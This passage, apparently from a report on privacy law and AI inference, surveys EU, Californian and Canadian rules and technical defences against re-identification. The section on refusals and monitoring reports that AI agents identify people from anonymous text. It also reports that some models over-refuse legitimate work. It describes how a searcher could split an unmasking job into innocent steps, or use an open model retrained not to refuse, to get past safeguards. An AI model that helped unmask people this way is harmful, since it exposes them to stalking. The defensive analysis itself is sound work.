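The CJEU applied similar reasoning to pseudonymous data in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

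The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. As Mondaq explains, Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to do so.

On 4 September 2025 the CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment, but it accepted that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but they were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could reasonably identify the writers. The SRB still had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify the people concerned.

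Suppose a European gym sends the same coded attendance log to a consultancy and a data broker. The log may be anonymous for the consultancy, which has nothing to match it against. The broker also has phone locations, and a few visits to the gym and other places could be enough to single out a member. The log would therefore be personal data for the broker.

### The fight over the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a test of this kind to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the wording quoted by IAPP, information would not be personal for a holder that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a potential later recipient could identify them.

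The first part roughly follows the SRB ruling, but the second is hard to reconcile with a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, in which the CJEU said that data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify people. Under the Commission's wording, a company that couldn't name anyone in a coded file could argue that it had no obligations to the people in it, even if it was offering the file to brokers who could name them.

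In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They said in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the definition went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow what counts as personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stops being personal. In a LinkedIn post that IAPP quoted, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights argued that the change would have made it easier for companies in a complex processing chain to claim that data was not personal from their own perspective.

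Supporters of the change want regulators to consider what a particular organisation can realistically do, rather than what anyone might do with a hypothetical tool. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, also objects to letting the EDPB define the limits of the law it enforces. Another argument is that companies have more reason to replace names with codes if doing so reduces their duties. For example, a hospital is more likely to share coded records with cancer researchers if the researchers don't take on all the hospital's duties.

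However, the proposed test might exclude less data than either side expects. It would depend on the means the holder is reasonably likely to use, and even a small company can now rent an AI agent. A company could promise never to use one, but regulators would have to decide whether to believe the promise.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, sided with the regulators. Its draft of 20 February removed the Commission's definition. According to Barczentewicz, the 21 May version moved the idea behind that definition to an explanatory passage about a holder's "actual" capabilities, and required the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymous and anonymous data within a year of the law taking effect. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing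 definition and adds standards for pseudonymous data.

The Council still has to agree a text with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the two agree, the old definition applies, as interpreted in the SRB case. Privacy campaigners are also dissatisfied with the rest of the Council's position. The group noyb, in *AI* (2026), accuses the member states of creating "massive loopholes" for AI.

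### Sensitive facts by deduction

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may use such data only under a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent. A company's legitimate interests, a common ground for using ordinary data, are not enough.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the CJEU considered whether ordinary data needs the protection given to sensitive data if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it. Lithuania required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. One man was penalised for not filing. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could often deduce it from the partner's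 name.

The court held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling covers any personal data that is "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information. Pinsent Masons notes that the court also ruled out the online publication of name-specific data about partners and close relatives, because the intrusion was disproportionate to the aim of fighting corruption.

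The court has since gone further. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it said that the extra protection applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for a non-prescription medicine from a pharmacy is health data even though the customer might be buying it for somebody else, because a "certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer is enough.

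The court didn't say how probable an inference about someone's health must be for the underlying data to count as health data. Suppose 1 per cent of a supermarket's customers are having chemotherapy, and buying ginger sweets doubles the odds that a customer is one of them. A customer who buys them then has about a 2 per cent chance of being in treatment. If 2 per cent is enough, almost every till receipt is health data, and the shop needs explicit consent to keep ordinary loyalty records. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the health data rules don't stop an insurer from using a model whose flags are right 8 per cent of the time, which may be accurate enough for the insurer to profit from refusing the people it flags.

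A strict reading would probably lead to many more consent boxes, which people would tick without knowing what their shopping reveals. Regulators couldn't pursue every shop, so they would have to choose which breaches to punish, and companies would struggle to predict those choices. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues that laws should regulate data according to harm and risk rather than by whether it is sensitive or ordinary, because inference makes that distinction unworkable.

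The CJEU has been clearer about facts that someone has made public. In Europe, disclosing such a fact once does not give a company permission to gather more evidence of it. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and in 2024 the court held that this did not entitle Meta to aggregate and analyse other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform, to target adverts.

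### A right to reasonable inferences

Under the GDPR, people have much stronger rights over data they provide than over conclusions companies draw from it. In 2014 the CJEU held that an immigration official's legal analysis of an application was not personal data, although it contained some. Three years later the court took a broader view and treated an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data, but did not give the candidate a way to correct a bad mark. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford argue that this makes inferences "economy class" personal data.

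Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

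People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. If an insurer had inferred Pruitt's illness from her shopping, it would have to both justify using ginger sweets as evidence and show that its model worked.

The right would be useful, but "acceptable" is a moral judgement, and people disagree about what an insurer may fairly consider. Companies also object that explanations could expose trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognise that their right would have to be balanced against this concern and freedom of expression, so courts could weaken it case by case.

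Requiring inferences to be reliable causes two further problems. A method can be reliable for a group and still be wrong about Pruitt, and she might have to disclose her medical history to prove the error. To test a pregnancy model, a company would need to know which people in a sample were pregnant, so a rule meant to protect sensitive information could make companies collect more of it.

Since 2019, court rulings have strengthened EU protections against some uses of inferences. In 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. These rulings help when a score largely decides the outcome, but not when a company merely stores or sells an inference such as "probably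 in cancer treatment".

### California's rules

California's privacy law explicitly counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose these inferences on request, even those it drew from public records, but does not have to reveal the algorithm it used.

The law exempts the public records themselves and much of what people make available to the general public. If Pruitt lived in California, a company might not have to show her its copy of her deed or her forum post, but it would have to show her that it had inferred an illness from them, provided she knew which company to ask. The distinction is sensible because an inference can have very different effects from the public information behind it.

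California's right to delete doesn't currently cover information a business obtained from a third party, so a shop that bought data about a customer's income could keep it after deleting its records of her purchases. Governor Newsom signed a bill on 27 September to close this gap from January 2027, according to *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator.

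#### One request to every registered broker

Under a separate law, the Delete Act, Californians can send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website called DROP. Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August 2026. According to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, they must collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days. If they can't resolve a request, they must still stop selling that person's data. The article lists inferences about income, religion and politics among the data brokers hold.

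CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported in early October that over 550,000 people had signed up. Data had been deleted by at least one broker for 99 per cent of them, and by 100 or more brokers for 70 per cent. By 24 November DROP had over 600,000 users, averaging more than 200 deletions each, according to a CalPrivacy statement quoted by Tobin (2026) in *The Fine Print*. That makes more than 120 million deletions, though only about 1.5 per cent of Californians had signed up.

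Tobin, who writes for a company with its own privacy app, points out that the brokers report these deletions themselves. A broker can also accurately report "record deleted" while keeping exempt data, backup copies and anything the person gave it directly. After deleting Pruitt's profile, for example, a broker could still have the deed with her daughter's name on it. The count therefore doesn't show how much a broker could still infer.

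Data brokers must undergo independent audits every three years, starting only in 2028. CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, proposed detailed rules for these audits in November, as Appel (2026) reports in *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*. CalPrivacy has also found brokers giving false details about what they collect and where they share it. Each can incur a fine of $200 a day, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

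Some brokers may not be on the register at all. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) compared five state registers, which together listed more than 750 brokers, and found gaps in compliance. In August CalPrivacy settled a registration case against SalesIntel, a Virginia company that advertised 200 million professional contacts and sold inferences about people's career changes (CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order*, 2026). Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for late registration by a Virginia broker, apparently SalesIntel. The fine equals $200 a day for 182 days, which is small for a business of that size.

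Ignoring deletion requests could cost far more, because the $200 fine applies to each request for each day it is ignored. A broker that ignored 1,700 requests for 30 days could owe $10.2 million. These fines give CalPrivacy a strong deterrent if it can find out which brokers are ignoring requests.

### Canada's debate on de-identification

Canada's federal privacy law also applies only to information about an identifiable person. Since a 2008 court case, the test has been whether there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone from the information, alone or combined with other available information. In 2023 the federal privacy commissioner applied this test to complaints about the Public Health Agency of Canada's use of phone-location data during the pandemic. He rejected the complaints because safeguards had reduced the risk of identification below a serious possibility.

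A 2022 bill, which died in January 2025, would have distinguished de-identified data, which still carries some risk of identification, from anonymised data, from which nobody could identify a person "by any means". Companies could have used de-identified data for internal research without consent. Industry groups objected that no useful dataset could meet the standard for anonymised data, and asked for a test that considered only reasonably foreseeable risks of identification. The privacy commissioner worried that the bill let organisations follow "generally accepted best practices" without defining them.

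One side was right that AI agents make it harder to promise that nobody could ever identify anyone. The other was right that an industry can generally accept a practice before anyone has tested it against the latest models.

Quebec's 2024 regulation requires an organisation that anonymises data to check whether anyone could single out a person, connect records about the same person, or infer personal information from other available data. The organisation must repeat the assessment periodically as technology changes. A later assessment can prevent further releases, but the organisation can't recall data it has already released.

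### Collection, inference or use

Lawmakers can restrict what organisations collect, what they infer, or how they use the result. Suppose an insurer sells policies that replace lost earnings, including during maternity leave, and 500 of its 10,000 female applicants are pregnant. It buys supermarket records and uses a model to predict from them which applicants are pregnant. The model flags 400 of the 500 pregnant women and 475 of the other 9,500. If the insurer refuses all 875, more than half of the women it refuses are not pregnant.

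| Target of the rule | What the insurer could not do | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Buy the purchase records | A supermarket that sells insurance could use its own records |
| Inference | Label an applicant pregnant without justifying it | A model could predict expensive claims without mentioning pregnancy |
| Use | Refuse an applicant or charge her more for being pregnant | The insurer could store the label, leak it or hand it to the police |

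A limit on what an insurer may collect takes effect earliest, and the insurer can't leak data it never receives. But supermarkets need some purchase records for refunds and safety recalls, and several, including Britain's Tesco, also sell insurance. If the rule lets applicants consent to sharing their records, women who aren't pregnant will have a reason to agree, and the insurer can infer that those who refuse are more likely to be pregnant.

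A limit on inference addresses the step of inferring pregnancy from purchases of lotion and vitamins, but it is hard to enforce. The insurer could train its model on past claims to predict which women will cost more based on their shopping habits. It would then refuse many of the same women without recording in its files that any of them was pregnant.

A regulator enforcing a limit on use could detect this by waiting to see which applicants gave birth and then comparing refusals. It should find about 80 refusals among 100 women who had been pregnant when they applied, compared with five among 100 who had not been. EU law already bans insurers from charging people differently because of the costs of pregnancy and maternity, however they predict those costs.

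The insurer could object that women who know they are pregnant have a strong reason to buy this cover, which makes it more expensive for everyone else. If each of the 500 claims cost $8,000, the total would be $4 million, or $400 for each applicant. Where the law allows, the insurer could deal with this openly, without looking at anyone's shopping, by making every customer wait ten months before claiming for maternity leave.

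Limits on use suit the insurer best because it makes thousands of decisions that a regulator can compare. They do little about a broker, which may sell the label without using it, so limits on collection and sale suit brokers better. A right to see inferences would help with both, since an applicant who found "probably pregnant" in her file could show it to the regulator.

In the United States, some of these limits could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The majority said that creating and sharing information counts as speech, and objected that the law singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. California's exemption for public information makes its law easier to defend against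 a First Amendment challenge.

A ban on inference would be especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it comes close to forbidding someone from forming an opinion. Limits on selling data have a mixed record in court. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on selling marketing lists drawn from credit files, partly because the information was of purely private concern. A rule that stopped insurers from refusing pregnant applicants would be the easiest to defend, since an insurer could still infer that a woman was pregnant and would only have to offer her the same policy as anyone else.

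## Technical defences and what each can protect

A legal limit on what an insurer may infer about Joan Pruitt works only if a regulator can find out when the insurer breaks it. Technical defences are meant to make the inference harder to draw. They can be applied before anyone collects her data, while an organisation stores it, when the organisation releases it, or when someone asks an AI model to analyse it.

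### Keeping data on the phone

A company can't hand over data it doesn't have. Google used to keep its users' Location History on its own servers, so police could send it a geofence warrant and learn whose phones had been near a crime. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some covered many innocent people, and users' privacy depended heavily on how hard Google's lawyers were willing to fight. In a brief to the court, Google described defeating a warrant that covered over a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. It had objected to more than 3,000 warrants since 2022, and the police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases.

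In December 2023 Google announced that it would move Location History records onto users' devices. By July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the records on its servers, and it told the court it could no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Users can still keep a backup online, but 9to5Google's *Google will store Location History, Maps Timeline on your device for privacy* reports that Google encrypts it end to end, so only the user can read it.

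This protects one set of records well, but the weather app that Pruitt opened at the cancer clinic can still send her location to an advertising exchange, and her phone company still has records of which towers her phone used. Police can also get a warrant for the phone itself once they have a suspect. Moving location records onto phones also doesn't stop reverse keyword warrants, which police use to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase in a set period. Marlow and Granick, two lawyers at the ACLU, welcomed Google's change but pointed to these warrants as a remaining problem.

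On-device storage works for a private record of someone's movements because nobody else needs to read it. It can't protect a forum post, which is meant for other people to read, or a shop's record of a sale.

### False trails and honest coin tosses

People can also hide the truth among false data. Helen Nissenbaum helped create TrackMeNot, a browser extension that mixes a person's real searches with automatic fake ones. But if Pruitt searches for chemotherapy side effects a dozen times, fake searches about football and tax law don't weaken the evidence that Pruitt has cancer. To mislead a model, the fake searches would have to suggest another explanation, such as a sister with cancer, and continue for months.

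False details in text work better, though not reliably. Wen and Li tested them on a sample of 143 artificial interviews, each already solved by at least one of their AI set-ups. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones changed less than 1 per cent of the characters and cut the average success rate from 75.1 to 34.2 per cent. Forty-four of the altered interviews were not solved by any set-up. However, several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still gave the right name. False details can also lead the searcher to the wrong person. In the main experiment, when an agent had the right name in its search results but chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6 per cent of the time.

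Randomised response controls how often people give false answers. In a survey that asks people whether they are having chemotherapy, for example, each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer honestly. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each person therefore has a three-quarters chance of giving the true answer.

If Pruitt answers "yes", she can say she was following the coin. A patient says "yes" three quarters of the time and anyone else a quarter of the time, so a "yes" triples the odds that she is a patient, which is the most that any single answer can raise them. Someone who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she was a patient, or odds of 1 to 99, should now put the odds at 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent.

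The survey still works for large groups. The expected share of "yes" answers is a quarter plus half the true share, so if 40 per cent say "yes", about 30 per cent have the characteristic. With 10,000 people, the estimate is typically off by about one percentage point. That is accurate enough for a characteristic that 30 per cent of people share, but too inaccurate to be useful for an illness that affects 1 per cent, because the error is about as large as the true share.

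Repeating the question also weakens the protection. If Pruitt tossed new coins for five surveys and said "yes" each time, the odds would triple five times, and a 1 per cent suspicion would become 71 per cent. Software that collects answers this way should toss the coins once and reuse the result.

### Limits on copying

A website can make the posts it holds harder to copy in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast anyone can download user data, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports.

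Suppose the gardening forum has three million posts, 300 of them by "heronwater", and lets each visitor read 1,000 a day. A company would need more than eight years to copy the whole forum, but Pruitt's ex-husband could read all of her posts in an afternoon. Download limits protect people against searches without suspicion, as practical obscurity did, but offer almost no protection to someone a particular person is looking for.

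A determined company can also get around the limit. If it spreads its requests over 1,000 internet addresses that look like different visitors, it can copy the forum in three days. The site can try to detect this, but stricter checks also shut out archives and researchers, and they can't remove copies that others have already made. The limits are still worth having, because they barely inconvenience ordinary readers and make the searches that affect the most people harder to run.

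### Hiding each record in a group

Organisations sometimes want to publish records about individuals, for example so that researchers can study a disease. Under k-anonymity, each published record must have the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. The publisher does this by making details vaguer, such as replacing an exact age with a range.

*ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues) uses the example of an invented hospital with 12 patients. The table condenses the example's data, with an x for each hidden digit. Every patient shares a postcode and age range with three others, so k is 4.

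| Postcode | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130xx | Under 30 | Heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 1485x | 40 or over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130xx | 30 to 39 | Cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in postcode 13053. She can't tell which of the last four records is his, but all four patients have cancer, so the data reveals his illness even though it satisfies k-anonymity.

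Background knowledge can also reveal a person's medical condition when the people in a group have different conditions. Alice's pen-friend Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman, is in the first group, so she has either heart disease or a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people and concludes that Umeko has the infection.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate that such uniform groups would be fairly common. If 60,000 records were divided into groups of five and three conditions were equally common, about 148 of the 12,000 groups would each contain only one condition, revealing the conditions of 740 people. The figure depends on the conditions being equally common. If only one patient in ten had cancer, about one in 100,000 groups of five would consist entirely of cancer patients.

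The proposed remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain a good mix of sensitive values, which would have protected Bob. But a simple version that only counts different values would accept a group whose values are breast cancer, lung cancer and leukaemia, even though this reveals that every member has cancer.

Both methods also require the publisher to guess which facts an outsider might know, which is hard with data like the Netflix ratings or forum posts.

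### Differential privacy

Exact totals can expose people even if a hospital publishes no individual records. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe someone who asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. If the answers differ by one, X has the trait. The database could refuse suspicious questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and a computer may have no practical way to spot every harmful pair of questions.

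Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the answers, and it sets a precise limit on what they can reveal about one person:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data. M is the randomised method that turns a dataset into a published result, and S is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair and every S, so one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

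The coin-toss survey meets this definition. A patient answers "yes" with probability three quarters and anyone else with probability one quarter, so e^ε, the ratio of the two, is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. In general, if q is the chance of a false answer, ε is ln((1 − q)/q) (*Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin*, 2015). *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* uses Bayes' rule to interpret e^ε, as in the calculation that raised a suspicion about Pruitt from 1 to 3 per cent.

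If patients trust a hospital with their true answers, it can add noise once, to the total, and get much more accurate statistics for the same ε. With ε at ln 3, the published number of chemotherapy patients would typically be off by about one, compared with about 90 in a coin-toss survey of 10,000 people. But the hospital then holds everyone's true answers, which hackers could steal or a court could demand.

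The privacy loss adds up here too. Two totals, each with ε at ln 3, can together multiply the odds by nine, which raises a 1 per cent suspicion to about 8 per cent. Dwork and Roth warn that overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy, whatever the method. An organisation therefore has to set a total budget for ε and stop answering when it runs out. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish the 2020 census data for drawing electoral districts. The same figures serve many users, and the Bureau can plan the noise in advance.

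The limit holds whatever else an outsider knows, which is a great advantage over k-anonymity. The publisher doesn't have to guess whether somebody has a voter list, a set of film ratings or a better AI model.

#### What it leaves exposed

Differential privacy limits what a dataset reveals because someone is in it. It doesn't limit what people can learn about her from everyone else. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study, so what harmed her was the finding and not her participation. (It may also have helped her, by persuading her to give up.)

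Dwork and Roth conclude that the study did not leak Mary's information. That is the right answer for someone deciding whether to join a study, and research would be impossible if every general finding counted as a privacy breach. But it is less reassuring for Pruitt, because a model trained with sound differential privacy could still learn that people who buy ginger sweets and soft cotton caps are often having chemotherapy. An insurer with her receipts could then apply that pattern to her.

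It also doesn't protect her own public posts. The noise goes into the statistics that an organisation publishes, so anyone who reads the gardening forum still sees exactly what "heronwater" wrote.

### Rewriting text

Protecting the posts themselves means changing their wording. The usual method is to mask names, places and organisations automatically, but most of the identifying meaning is in the rest of the text. A sentence such as "I ran the river clean-up for eight years before I moved to the clinic" contains no name to mask, but it is true of very few people. When Wen and Li ran Presidio, Microsoft's widely used masking tool, on their 143 interviews, at least one AI set-up could still name 85.3 per cent of the people.

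An LLM can look for such phrases. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a system called AURA that works in three stages:

1. A model with web search lists the details that could identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard ones such as age and occupation.
2. A model rewrites the transcript repeatedly to hide those details. AURA then compares the result with the original to find the phrases that need replacing.
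3. A model drafts several sets of replacements for those phrases and leaves the rest of the text alone. AURA picks the version that gives away least, and uses the amount of lost meaning to break ties.

The test used 53 of the interviews that Anthropic published, each of which an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. Three AI models tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten text. To measure how useful that text remained, another model checked how many of 4,758 links between a speaker's background and what they had said, such as a teacher's distrust of automated marking, were still recoverable.

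| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Links kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One LLM rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One LLM rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier LLM anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA offers the best compromise here. Its privacy advantage came mostly from the first stage, because when it hid only the eight standard details, the models identified between 3 and 14 people. With the same eight details and the same underlying model as the earlier anonymiser, it kept 6.4 percentage points more of the links, though given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 13 points.

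Differentially private rewriting did badly because it adds noise word by word. At ε = 10, the text was useless for analysis. The formal guarantee was still weak because ε applies to each word, so the basic bound for a 1,000-word transcript is 10,000. Differential privacy works very well for a hospital's totals, but it is poorly suited to an interview because the interview's value lies in what one person said.

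All 53 speakers were already identifiable, so the share at risk in an ordinary set of interviews would be lower. But even zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AURA offers no formal guarantee and that a different attacker might find clues these three missed.

Wen and Li's results, published five months later with newer models, suggest this concern is real. They trained a small model on earlier agents' searches to find revealing phrases. Deleting those phrases cut the average success rate to 35.1 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent after masking names, but the most successful set-up still named 55.9 per cent of the people. They did not test AURA, so the two methods can't be ranked directly.

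Developers are also trying to make rewriting more practical. AURA did about as well with models that anyone can run on their own machines. Running a model locally avoids sending the original text to an AI company, which would create another copy of it. *GRASP* (2026) describes training a single model to rewrite a text, attack its own rewrite and judge how much meaning survived. In any such self-test, the model can't remove clues it fails to detect, and a later model may detect them.

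### Refusals

Once the text is public, the last point at which someone can be protected is when a searcher asks a model to analyse it. A business can instruct its AI agent not to identify people. Ko and colleagues tested such an instruction on agents that had been linking anonymous records to named people during routine analysis. It cut Claude 4.5's linking rate from 77 to 7 per cent, while the model's task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Pruitt's supermarket could use such an instruction to stop an analyst from identifying her by accident.

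The loss of usefulness was greater when the user named a customer and asked for that customer's anonymous record. Claude almost stopped linking customers to their records, but its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work. GPT-5 almost stopped too, but its score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

Wen and Li tested a privacy instruction on 12 set-ups in which the user openly asked for a name. The average success rate at naming people fell to 21.6 per cent, lower than with any of their changes to the text, but results varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest version of GPT-5.6 Terra named nobody, Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half the people, and Llama 4 Maverick named people slightly more often than it did without the instruction.

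Withholding the name did not always protect the person much, either. In 58 per cent of the answers that withheld it, the model still described the person in detail. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named both institutions, which would be enough for anyone to identify the person with a manual search. In 37 per cent, the agent had already found the name, so it could still be in the search log.

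The main limitation is that whoever runs the agent writes the instruction. Pruitt's ex-husband would leave it out, and would then face only the refusals the AI company had trained into the model. Li and colleagues used three commercial models in 2,862 attempts to identify people and observed no refusals.

Companies could train their models to refuse more often, but a searcher can divide the job into innocent-looking steps. He could ask one model to summarise a gardener's posts, search the web for women in Pittsburgh who fit the summary, and ask another model which of five biographies fits it best. Recruiters, genealogists and historians make similar requests, and a model that refused them all would be useless to them for this work. If the model sees only one step, it can't tell the searcher from a genealogist. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking their own method because it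 consists of ordinary summarising, searching and ranking.

An open model removes the obstacle altogether, because users can retrain it not to refuse.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that anonymising text only reduces the clues, and proposes that writers also append a string of characters chosen to make a model refuse to analyse the text. This is ingenious, but it can hardly prevent inference in general, despite the paper's claim, because a searcher who noticed the string could delete it or try a model that ignored it.

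### Monitoring by AI companies

An AI company can watch for misuse across many requests instead of judging each one separately. This works best against bulk searches, because someone who summarises 10,000 strangers' profiles in a night stands out. Someone who investigates one woman looks like any other user, and if he uses a different company's AI for each step, no company sees the whole search.

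Monitoring also requires the company to analyse conversations that people consider private, and most of the ones it flags may be innocent. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt to unmask somebody, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. In 100 million conversations, it would catch 900 attempts and flag about 100,000 innocent conversations. If employees read everything it flagged, fewer than one in a hundred would be a real attempt, and they might also read private medical questions, such as one about a metallic taste during chemotherapy.

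Detecting a search that someone has split into steps is even more intrusive, because the company would have to keep conversations for longer and connect them across days and accounts. The defence would itself aggregate users' personal data, and hackers, courts and the company's own advertising department might all want the combined records. Lermen and colleagues recommend considering monitoring but don't estimate how much it would harm users' privacy.

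A company can make monitoring less intrusive by having software check conversations and keep only a count of warnings for each account. Employees would read anything only after many warnings. This would miss most searches for a single person but catch many bulk searches, which affect far more people. It would also leave much less data to steal.

### Matching defences to threats

The table compares how well each defence protects against linking records, inferring unstated facts, and searching for the person behind an account.

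| Defence | Linking | Inference | Identity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device storage | Strong for the data kept there | Strong for the data kept there | No effect on public posts |
| Deliberate false data | Some, if the lies are consistent | Some; randomised response limits what each answer reveals | Moderate, but may point to a stranger |
| Limits on scraping and export | Slows bulk matching | Slows bulk profiling | Weak against a search for one person |
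| k-anonymity | Good if the publisher knows which facts outsiders have | Fails if a group shares the sensitive value | Poor fit for ordinary writing |
| Differential privacy | Strong for published statistics | Protects a person's contribution, not against patterns learned from others | No effect on a person's own posts |
| LLM text anonymisation | Good, without a guarantee | Removes many clues | Good against the models tested, weaker against newer ones |
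| Refusals and monitoring | Good against accidental linking | Weak, because summarising a text is ordinary use | Deters casual and bulk searches, but not split tasks or open models |
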